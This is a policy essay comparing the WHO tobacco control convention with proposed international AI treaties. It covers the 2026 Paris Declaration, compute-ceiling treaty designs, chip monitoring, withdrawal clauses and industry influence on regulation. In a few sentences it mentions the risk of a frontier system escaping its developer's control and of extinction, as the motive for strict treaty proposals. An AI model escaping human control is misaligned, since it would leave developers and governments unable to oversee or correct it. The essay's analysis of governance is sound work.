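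On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed another declaration in Paris. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text the next day as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), labelling it a "diplomatic statement". The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Singapore and Google are not among the signatories.

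The signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have a way to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. For incidents, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

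Some of these promises are more specific than anything in the Council of Europe's treaty, and companies made them directly. But the promises are political, so a company that breaks one faces no legal consequence under the declaration. The declaration does not mention Singapore's idea or any other convention, although it lists several earlier initiatives it builds on, including a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that is apparently the Finnish and Norwegian declaration.

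China has taken a different route. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its seat in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, Belarus and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

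| Initiative in 2026 | Supporters | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 16 July | 29 countries | Treaty, binding on its members once in force |
| Finnish and Norwegian declaration, September | More than 20 countries and the EU | Not binding |
| Singapore's call, 26 September | Singapore, with a similar call from Turkey | A speech |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine countries and nine companies | Not binding |

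Only the Shanghai agreement is a treaty. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance, which suggests a forum rather than a set of limits on AI. Its members could be legally bound to take part but free to develop whatever AI they liked.

These events partly match what Villalobos and Maas feared. A group led by China has founded its own institution, while many of the richer democracies have signed declarations on safety. None of the founders that Stan names signed in Paris. The division is not complete, since Bahrain and Sierra Leone signed there, and the United States belongs to neither group. But the United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of AI in general terms, and they have not both signed any of the 2026 texts. A convention that brought them together would be more useful now than in 2024,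 and probably harder to negotiate.

### A treaty that starts with limits

Some researchers think a framework would come too late to help. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would impose strict limits from the first day. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods.

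The main proposed limit is on the total number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. This ceiling is low enough that nobody could again train a model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the maximum. People could keep using models that already exist.

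To enforce the limit, governments would find the specialised chips used to train AI and move them into monitored facilities. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 US dollars in 2025, would have to keep them there. Inspectors would have physical access, at least at first. States that refused to take part would face export controls and sanctions, and possibly stronger action to disrupt their projects.

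The treaty would also restrict some research. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think the limit on training would fail without it, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without approval. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could monitor it through interviews and whistleblowers.

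Supporters of a framework say governments should wait for better information before setting detailed rules. Scher and colleagues see the same uncertainty as a reason to set limits now. Nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous system, so they want to limit training to well below the point where danger might begin. They also think delay makes a treaty harder to enforce, because chips spread to more countries and governments have time to build secret facilities. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

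Whether governments should act depends on which mistake would be worse. Waiting would allow irreversible damage if Scher and colleagues are right, while acting would mean giving up many benefits of AI, possibly for decades, if they are wrong. A small chance of extinction can justify a large sacrifice, but a government that thinks the chance is close to zero will not make it.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, so they describe a route that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and adds stricter rules in stages. This approach resembles a framework convention, except that its end point is fixed from the start.

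*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that lies between the two. It reviews earlier proposals, including the one by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, and recommends strict oversight of any training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could stop the work if it found the risk unacceptable. Developers that passed could continue, so the treaty would restrict them much less than a general ban. But it relies on auditors recognising a dangerous system in time, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can.

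### Changing the rules and leaving

A treaty on a fast-moving technology needs a quick way to change its rules. In the design by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, the commission would keep reassessing each type of AI as technology and safeguards changed, and the council could change the risk levels themselves. A prohibition would end when better safeguards lowered the system's risk. The conditional treaty also handles systems individually, so it can loosen its requirements as research improves without lifting them for everyone.

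Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the training limits after the treaty takes effect. An executive council would govern the agreement. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, because a rule is easier to change when few governments have to agree. Smaller countries would therefore have to accept limits that two other countries could change. The restrictions would last until the danger had passed. Possible conditions for lifting them include years of proven success in making AI systems safe, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global supervision.

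Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks more closely at the conditions for ending a treaty. Finke found that none of the main agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer specified when the whole treaty would have achieved its purpose and should end. Their exit clauses mostly concern a single state that wants to leave.

States have used treaty withdrawal clauses. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and has twice given notice that it was leaving the Paris Agreement. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but many other parties do not recognise its departure. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention generally does not allow a state to leave without the other parties' consent, unless the parties intended to permit it or the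 nature of the treaty implies such a right. Neither Cass-Beggs and colleagues nor Villalobos and Maas discuss withdrawal, so negotiators using their designs would have to settle it.

Finke's recommendation assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, and that a country outside the agreement could still catch up. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end the agreement.

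A party could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If an outsider suddenly bought enough chips to compete, the parties would be free to respond by the time its data centre was ready. Without such an outsider, Finke would not include the right to withdraw at all.

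This turns the ozone model around, as Finke points out: the restrictions come first, and governments decide later when to relax them.

| Design | What applies first | How the rules change | When the limits end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | General principles, then risk levels in a protocol | Decisions by a council with scientific advice | System by system, as safeguards improve |
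| Villalobos and Maas | Specific duties where states agree, general ones elsewhere | COP decisions and new protocols | No end proposed |
| Scher and colleagues | A ceiling on training and limits on research | A council led by the United States and China | When the danger has passed |
| Conditional treaty | Audits of large training runs | Adaptation to new research | System by system, after a successful audit |
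| Finke | A ceiling on training for five years | A new organisation proposes conditions | When the parties accept the conditions, or let the agreement end |

When a treaty sets limits matters most if governments cannot agree. Under an ordinary framework convention, companies face no treaty limits until the parties adopt a protocol, so a deadlock favours the governments that oppose limits. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would keep its limits in place during a deadlock, and governments that wanted to relax them would have to persuade the others.

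The limits in Finke's version hold for five years, but extending them needs agreement, so a government that wants to resume development can refuse and wait. Finke also recognises that developers who expect a limit to lapse can use the time until then to prepare to expand. On the other hand, a government that is unsure about the risks is more likely to sign a treaty that ends after five years than one that could bind it for decades.

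## How far the tobacco experience applies to AI

Few writers on AI governance have used the tobacco convention as more than a passing example. Villalobos and Maas cite its Article 6, on taxes, in a footnote to illustrate a minimum that ambitious governments may exceed. They also warn that many proposals for AI institutions rest on loose analogies, which could lead governments to copy an institution that does not suit the problem.

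The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) includes the tobacco convention in a table of precedents for AI. The convention shares the public health row with the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The lesson given for both is rapid response to crises that cross borders. That lesson fits the Regulations but not the tobacco convention, which has no emergency procedure and deals with a harm that takes decades to develop.

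Detailed comparisons between AI and the tobacco treaty seem to be rare. The closest work compares the companies in the two industries. Other precedents are more popular than the tobacco treaty. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars draw on arms control treaties and on the international bodies for aviation, climate science and particle physics. *International Agreements on AI Safety* gives the climate convention and the Council of Europe's AI treaty as its examples of framework conventions.

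The word "framework" in the tobacco convention's title can also mislead people who cite it. Zhou (2020), writing about alcohol, calls the name largely historical. WHO first planned a treaty like the climate convention, but governments ended up with one that requires extensive domestic regulation. British American Tobacco argued unsuccessfully in a Kenyan court that the convention imposed no substantive duties because it was only a framework. An AI treaty that left nearly everything to protocols would therefore be a different kind of treaty, and the tobacco record would offer little evidence of how it would perform.

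### Agreement about harm

When governments negotiated the tobacco convention, they already accepted that smoking killed millions of people a year. They have no comparable agreement about the dangers of frontier AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites the contrast between this lack of agreement and the unified international response to the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945.

Harm from AI is also harder to trace than harm from tobacco. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares large technology companies with tobacco companies, but concedes that it is much easier to point to a death than to show that a recommendation algorithm has hurt democracy. It adds that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

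Governments do agree about some harms, such as fraud using faked voices and videos. The World Internet Conference report puts the number of documented AI incidents at about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from a monitor that relies on news reports, so greater press interest may explain part of the rise. They also provide little evidence about whether people could lose control of a future system, the danger that motivates the strictest treaty proposals.

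The tobacco convention therefore barely tested the idea that joint research can bring governments to agree on the facts. E-cigarettes are a better test, because the COP has discussed them since 2014 without settling how to regulate them. A speaker at the World Policy Conference blamed this on disagreement among scientists and a constant flow of new products, and AI has both.

Companies can make scientific disagreement look greater than it is. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) mixes quotations from recent debates on AI regulation with others from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels, and asks readers to guess which is which. The similarity is a reason to check who is making the AI arguments, but it does not show that they are wrong. Tobacco companies denied what their own scientists had found, whereas researchers with no ties to AI companies disagree about how dangerous the technology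 is.

### What a country gains by acting alone

If Uruguay persuades its people to smoke less, fewer Uruguayans die of lung cancer, even if Argentina does nothing. Uruguay also spends less on treating smokers, and if it raises tobacco taxes, it usually collects more money. It has little reason to wait for its neighbours. The convention gave countries like Uruguay common standards and evidence to use in court. With the main exception of smuggling controls, it did not require a sacrifice that would benefit them only if other countries made it too.

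A country that limits frontier AI may fear that a rival will carry on and gain a military or economic lead. It would then lose some of the benefits of AI and still face the danger from the rival's systems. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one of two rival countries, with higher scores being better.

| | Rival limits AI | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Country limits AI | 3 | 0 |
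| Country continues | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If being the only country to continue is worth 4, a country does better by continuing whether or not its rival does. The same is true for its rival, so both continue and score 1, although both would score 3 if they limited AI. A treaty would have to punish countries that break the limit, for example with trade penalties.

If continuing alone is worth 2, the country prefers to limit AI as long as its rival does too. It continues only because it doubts that its rival will limit AI. In this case, a treaty mainly has to provide reliable inspection.

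The right number depends partly on how dangerous governments believe frontier AI is. A government that expects a system to escape its maker's control gains little from building it first. Better evidence of danger could therefore turn the harder problem into the easier one, although neither government would learn from it what the other was doing.

*What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dismisses the argument that "we can't stop until they do" and maintains that countries with clear, shared goals end up with strong treaties. On this view, governments should ask whether they face a joint risk and whether they can verify a limit, and leave the exact rules to the negotiators. This is persuasive for governments that want the limit and distrust each other, but it does not help with a government that cares more about leading in AI than about the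 risk.

Companies also stand to benefit from talk of a race. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied news coverage of AI policy and found that appeals to the national interest, including warnings about "falling behind", were among the most common arguments against regulation. Villalobos and Maas refer to the "rhetoric" of AI arms races and cite critics of the idea. But the fear of falling behind could still be well founded even if it suits companies, and governments will act on it as long as they believe it.

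Much AI regulation does not involve this problem. A country that stops employers from using biased recruitment software protects its own job applicants, whatever other countries do. It can apply the rule to foreign software sold there, as Uruguay applied its packaging rules to Marlboro.

### Companies and the states behind them

Both industries are concentrated. A few multinationals and state companies sell most of the world's cigarettes, and a few companies, mainly American and Chinese, build most of the leading AI models. Concentration can make regulation easier, as it did for CFCs, which a small number of firms made.

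However, governments want different things from the two industries. Burci, in *Global health disruptors*, writes that the tobacco convention rejects an entire commercial sector, which "should ideally go out of business". Hardly any government wants that for AI. Birhane and colleagues point out that governments depend heavily on large technology companies' infrastructure and that many see AI as central to their growth plans.

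In most countries, health ministries that wanted tobacco control had to win over the finance, trade and agriculture ministries. A ministry that wants limits on frontier AI also has to win over the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which want to use it. The Council of Europe's AI treaty reflects this. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects the treaty's exemptions, including those for most private-sector activities, to limit its effectiveness. AI policy in the leading countries therefore looks more like tobacco policy in China, where the state has a large stake in the industry, than tobacco policy in a country that buys its cigarettes from foreign companies.

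The tobacco convention could function without the United States, but a treaty limiting frontier AI would leave out most of the leading developers if the United States and China did not join.

Burci attributes the tobacco convention to a "possibly unique" combination of circumstances, including a powerful head of WHO, well-funded campaign groups, rising health costs and a growing stigma around smoking. AI has active campaigners, but no international agency has the standing on AI that WHO has on tobacco, and no government faces costs from AI comparable to the cost of treating smokers.

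### Finding violations

An inspector can measure the warning on a cigarette pack with a ruler, and any customer can see whether people are smoking in a bar. Tobacco rules are harder to check when companies act out of sight, as in smuggling and private lobbying.

Frontier models are also trained out of sight, in data centres, and a developer may use a model internally for months without releasing it. Inspectors could count the chips and measure the electricity, but the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher supports a ban on large training runs but acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

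Outsiders also have less evidence about the effects of AI than they had about those of smoking. Epidemiologists could compare smokers with non-smokers without data from cigarette companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how technology companies restrict access to the data that policymakers need. The companies' researchers have no duty to publish, and the companies' research budgets are far larger than those of the richest university laboratories.

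Some AI rules are nearly as easy to check as a cigarette packet. Anyone with access to a released chatbot can test whether it tells users that it is a machine or will help with a fraud. Unreleased models are the hardest to check, and they are also the models a treaty on frontier AI would most need to cover.

### Treaty time and AI time

The World Health Assembly gave negotiators their mandate for the tobacco convention in May 1999. The table shows how long each step took and when each would fall if governments began work on an AI treaty in January 2027 and moved at the same pace.

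| Step | Tobacco | Years after mandate | AI at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | May 1999 | 0 | January 2027 |
| Convention adopted | May 2003 | 4.0 | January 2031 |
| Convention in force | February 2005 | 5.8 | October 2032 |
| Protocol adopted | November 2012 | 13.5 | Mid-2040 |
| Protocol in force | September 2018 | 19.3 | May 2046 |
| Packet codes due in the first countries | September 2023 | 24.3 | May 2051 |

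AI is advancing much faster than the tobacco negotiations did. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). In the 13 months after the tobacco working group first met, governments held only one negotiating session.

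The index measures paid work, not danger, and its score cannot rise sixteenfold again because it is capped at 100 per cent. But rules based on what agents could do in October 2025 would have been badly out of date a year later. The World Internet Conference report describes the same mismatch between international rule-making, which takes years, and AI systems, which change every month or even every week.

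An AI treaty could be negotiated faster than the tobacco treaty was. Governments negotiated the ban on anti-personnel mines within a year, and they adopted the Montreal Protocol two and a half years after its parent treaty. A convention could also set up a body to update its rules rather than name particular AI models, but that body would have to act much faster than the tobacco COP.

### Which AI rules are closest to tobacco rules

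The tobacco convention is a better guide to some AI rules than to others. The table compares several possible rules on two of the points above and gives the nearest equivalent of each in tobacco control.

| AI rule | Does a country gain by acting alone? | How easily can outsiders check it? | Nearest tobacco rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots must say that they are machines | Yes | Easily, by using them | Packet warnings |
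| Age limits for AI companions | Yes | Fairly easily, with test accounts | Sales to minors |
| Developers must report serious incidents | Yes, though less if others do not share reports | With difficulty, if a company hides them | Disclosure of product contents |
| Governments must track advanced chips | Only partly, since chips can cross borders | With records from several countries | Illicit trade protocol |
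| Limits on training frontier models | Perhaps not, if rivals continue | Only with inspections | None |

A government could adopt the first two rules without waiting for a treaty, although an agreed standard would help it defend them. The chip rule has the same weakness as the illicit trade protocol, because smugglers can route goods through countries that keep no records. The tobacco convention offers no model for the last rule, because it never had to make one country's restraint depend on another's.

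### An Article 5.3 for AI

Article 5.3 requires governments to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests. Abdalla and Abdalla ask readers to imagine a large health conference in 2019 where tobacco companies pay for the event and many of its speakers. Under Article 5.3, policymakers would not turn to those speakers for advice. Yet technology companies pay for machine learning conferences and researchers, and many people in the field see no problem with this.

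The tobacco industry had long used research money to improve its reputation. In 1954 the companies placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protected public health. By 1986 their research council had spent over 130 million US dollars and could point to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. But lawyers often decided what to fund. They rejected proposals that accepted nicotine was addictive and preferred research that attributed lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds.

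Abdalla and Abdalla examined how far technology companies fund computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 had received money directly from a large technology company. Among 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 had received such money, and 32 had some financial link, counting past jobs and student funding.

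The figure of 32 out of 33 overstates what Abdalla and Abdalla could establish, because they found too little information on another 16 professors who had written on AI ethics. If none of those 16 had links to the industry, the share would be 65 per cent instead of 97. The four universities are also among the richest and most closely connected to the industry. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies meant to distort research. They could show what tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits had exposed those companies' documents, and they had no such documents from technology companies.

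Birhane and colleagues identified 27 ways in which companies can bend regulation to their own interests, including lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials. They then found 249 examples in 100 news articles about the final talks on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France, according to their summary. The study shows a wide range of methods, but it does not measure how often companies use them or whether they changed any law. Birhane and colleagues conclude from the tobacco experience that governments need binding rules on contact with industry, along with transparency and protection for independent research.

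The usual objection to applying the tobacco experience to AI is that regulators need AI companies' expertise and access to their systems. A health ministry can write a smoking ban without help from Philip Morris, but a regulator that wants to know whether an unreleased model can design a pathogen needs access to the model and probably has to talk to the people who built it. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical research is nearly impossible without access that only the companies can give.

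But relying on companies for help also makes regulators easier to influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, and AI has all three. Regulators' need for help is therefore a reason both to allow contact with companies and to control it.

Abdalla and Abdalla suggest laws that force companies to open their systems to independent academics, so that access would not depend on a company's goodwill. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes private regulators that would sell oversight to AI companies and answer to the government. A government might then supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and it would have several sources of expertise. *Regulatory Markets* acknowledges that these regulators could collude with the companies they oversee. This is a serious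 weakness, since those companies would be paying them.

A strict ban on advice from anyone with industry ties would also leave governments short of experts. If Abdalla and Abdalla's figures are typical of leading universities, the ban would exclude most of the academics who study the ethics of AI. It would rule out the World Internet Conference report too, because its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax.

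The moral case for excluding AI companies from policymaking is also weaker than it was for tobacco companies. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* (McHardy, 2021) argues for applying the tobacco approach to other industries "whose profit lies in harming health", such as alcohol and gambling. AI companies may cause serious harm, but most of their income does not depend on it. *Applying a Commercial Determinants of Health Lens* notes that even tobacco companies were treated as legitimate participants in policy for decades, until their internal documents came out in the 1990s.

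A better aim for AI is to limit undue influence while keeping the benefits of legitimate contact, which *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking* (Kaur and May, 2025) proposes for competition policy. Several of the Article 5.3 guidelines would serve this aim with little change. Officials could publish records of their meetings with AI companies, declare shares and past jobs, and refuse draft laws written by companies. They could require technical information by law instead of asking companies to volunteer it. A company's engineers could explain how a model works, but they should have no vote on whether it is safe enough to release.

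Campaigners in Europe already make similar demands under existing rules. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties warns about industry influence on the experts who advise on enforcing the AI Act, and cites Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison with tobacco. The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU’s AI envoy has a conflict of interest* describes how four groups asked the European Commission to revoke its AI envoy's appointment. They relied on the Commission's own rules for special advisers, so they did not need a treaty.

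### Lessons that need no treaty

Zhou asked how much a treaty would add to alcohol control. Alcohol kills about three million people a year, and some researchers want a convention like the one on tobacco. In February 2020, WHO's Executive Board considered a proposal for a binding instrument but agreed to prepare an action plan instead. Zhou thought agreement on a treaty might be difficult until at least 2030, so she looked at what governments could do without one.

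She concludes that a non-binding agreement could achieve many of the same goals if it had clear commitments, good monitoring and enough money. For example, WHO's reports on its voluntary MPOWER programme are detailed, like those the tobacco convention requires. Campaigners against HIV made great progress without an HIV treaty by using human rights law.

The HIV example supports her argument better than MPOWER does. WHO launched MPOWER after the convention was in force, to help countries carry out measures from it, so the programme does not show what would have happened without a treaty.

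Alcohol regulation also offers a warning for AI governance. Burci notes that rules on alcohol and processed food still rely largely on voluntary commitments, and he suspects that the tobacco convention's "heavy" approach discouraged governments from making more treaties. *How the alcohol industry fought against pregnancy warning labels in France* examines 20 years of press coverage and recommends a convention on alcohol, because companies lobby individual governments so effectively. A voluntary agreement may be easier to reach, but companies can then lobby each government to ignore it.

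Zhou thinks a binding treaty has particular effects in national courts. When campaigners in the Netherlands challenged exemptions from the smoking ban, the Hague Court of Appeal read Article 8 of the tobacco convention together with its guidelines and struck the exemptions down. A voluntary code would not have given the court a treaty duty to interpret.

Governments could apply much of the tobacco experience to AI now. They could agree on common tests, publish comparable reports and pay for independent research, and campaigners could rank governments on their dealings with AI companies. *Taming Tobacco* (2026), a blog post about controlling technology companies, credits progress on smoking to a combination of lawsuits, journalism, public campaigns and regulation, none of which was enough alone. The convention helped by giving health ministries political cover and legal tools. The post does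 not measure how much each element contributed, but most could be used against AI companies without an international agreement.

A treaty would be more useful where a government will restrain its own developers only if its rivals do the same. The government would need to know what those rivals were doing and what would happen if they cheated, and voluntary reports would give it little assurance. The tobacco convention has no inspectors or penalties, so negotiators would learn more about verification and enforcement from arms control.
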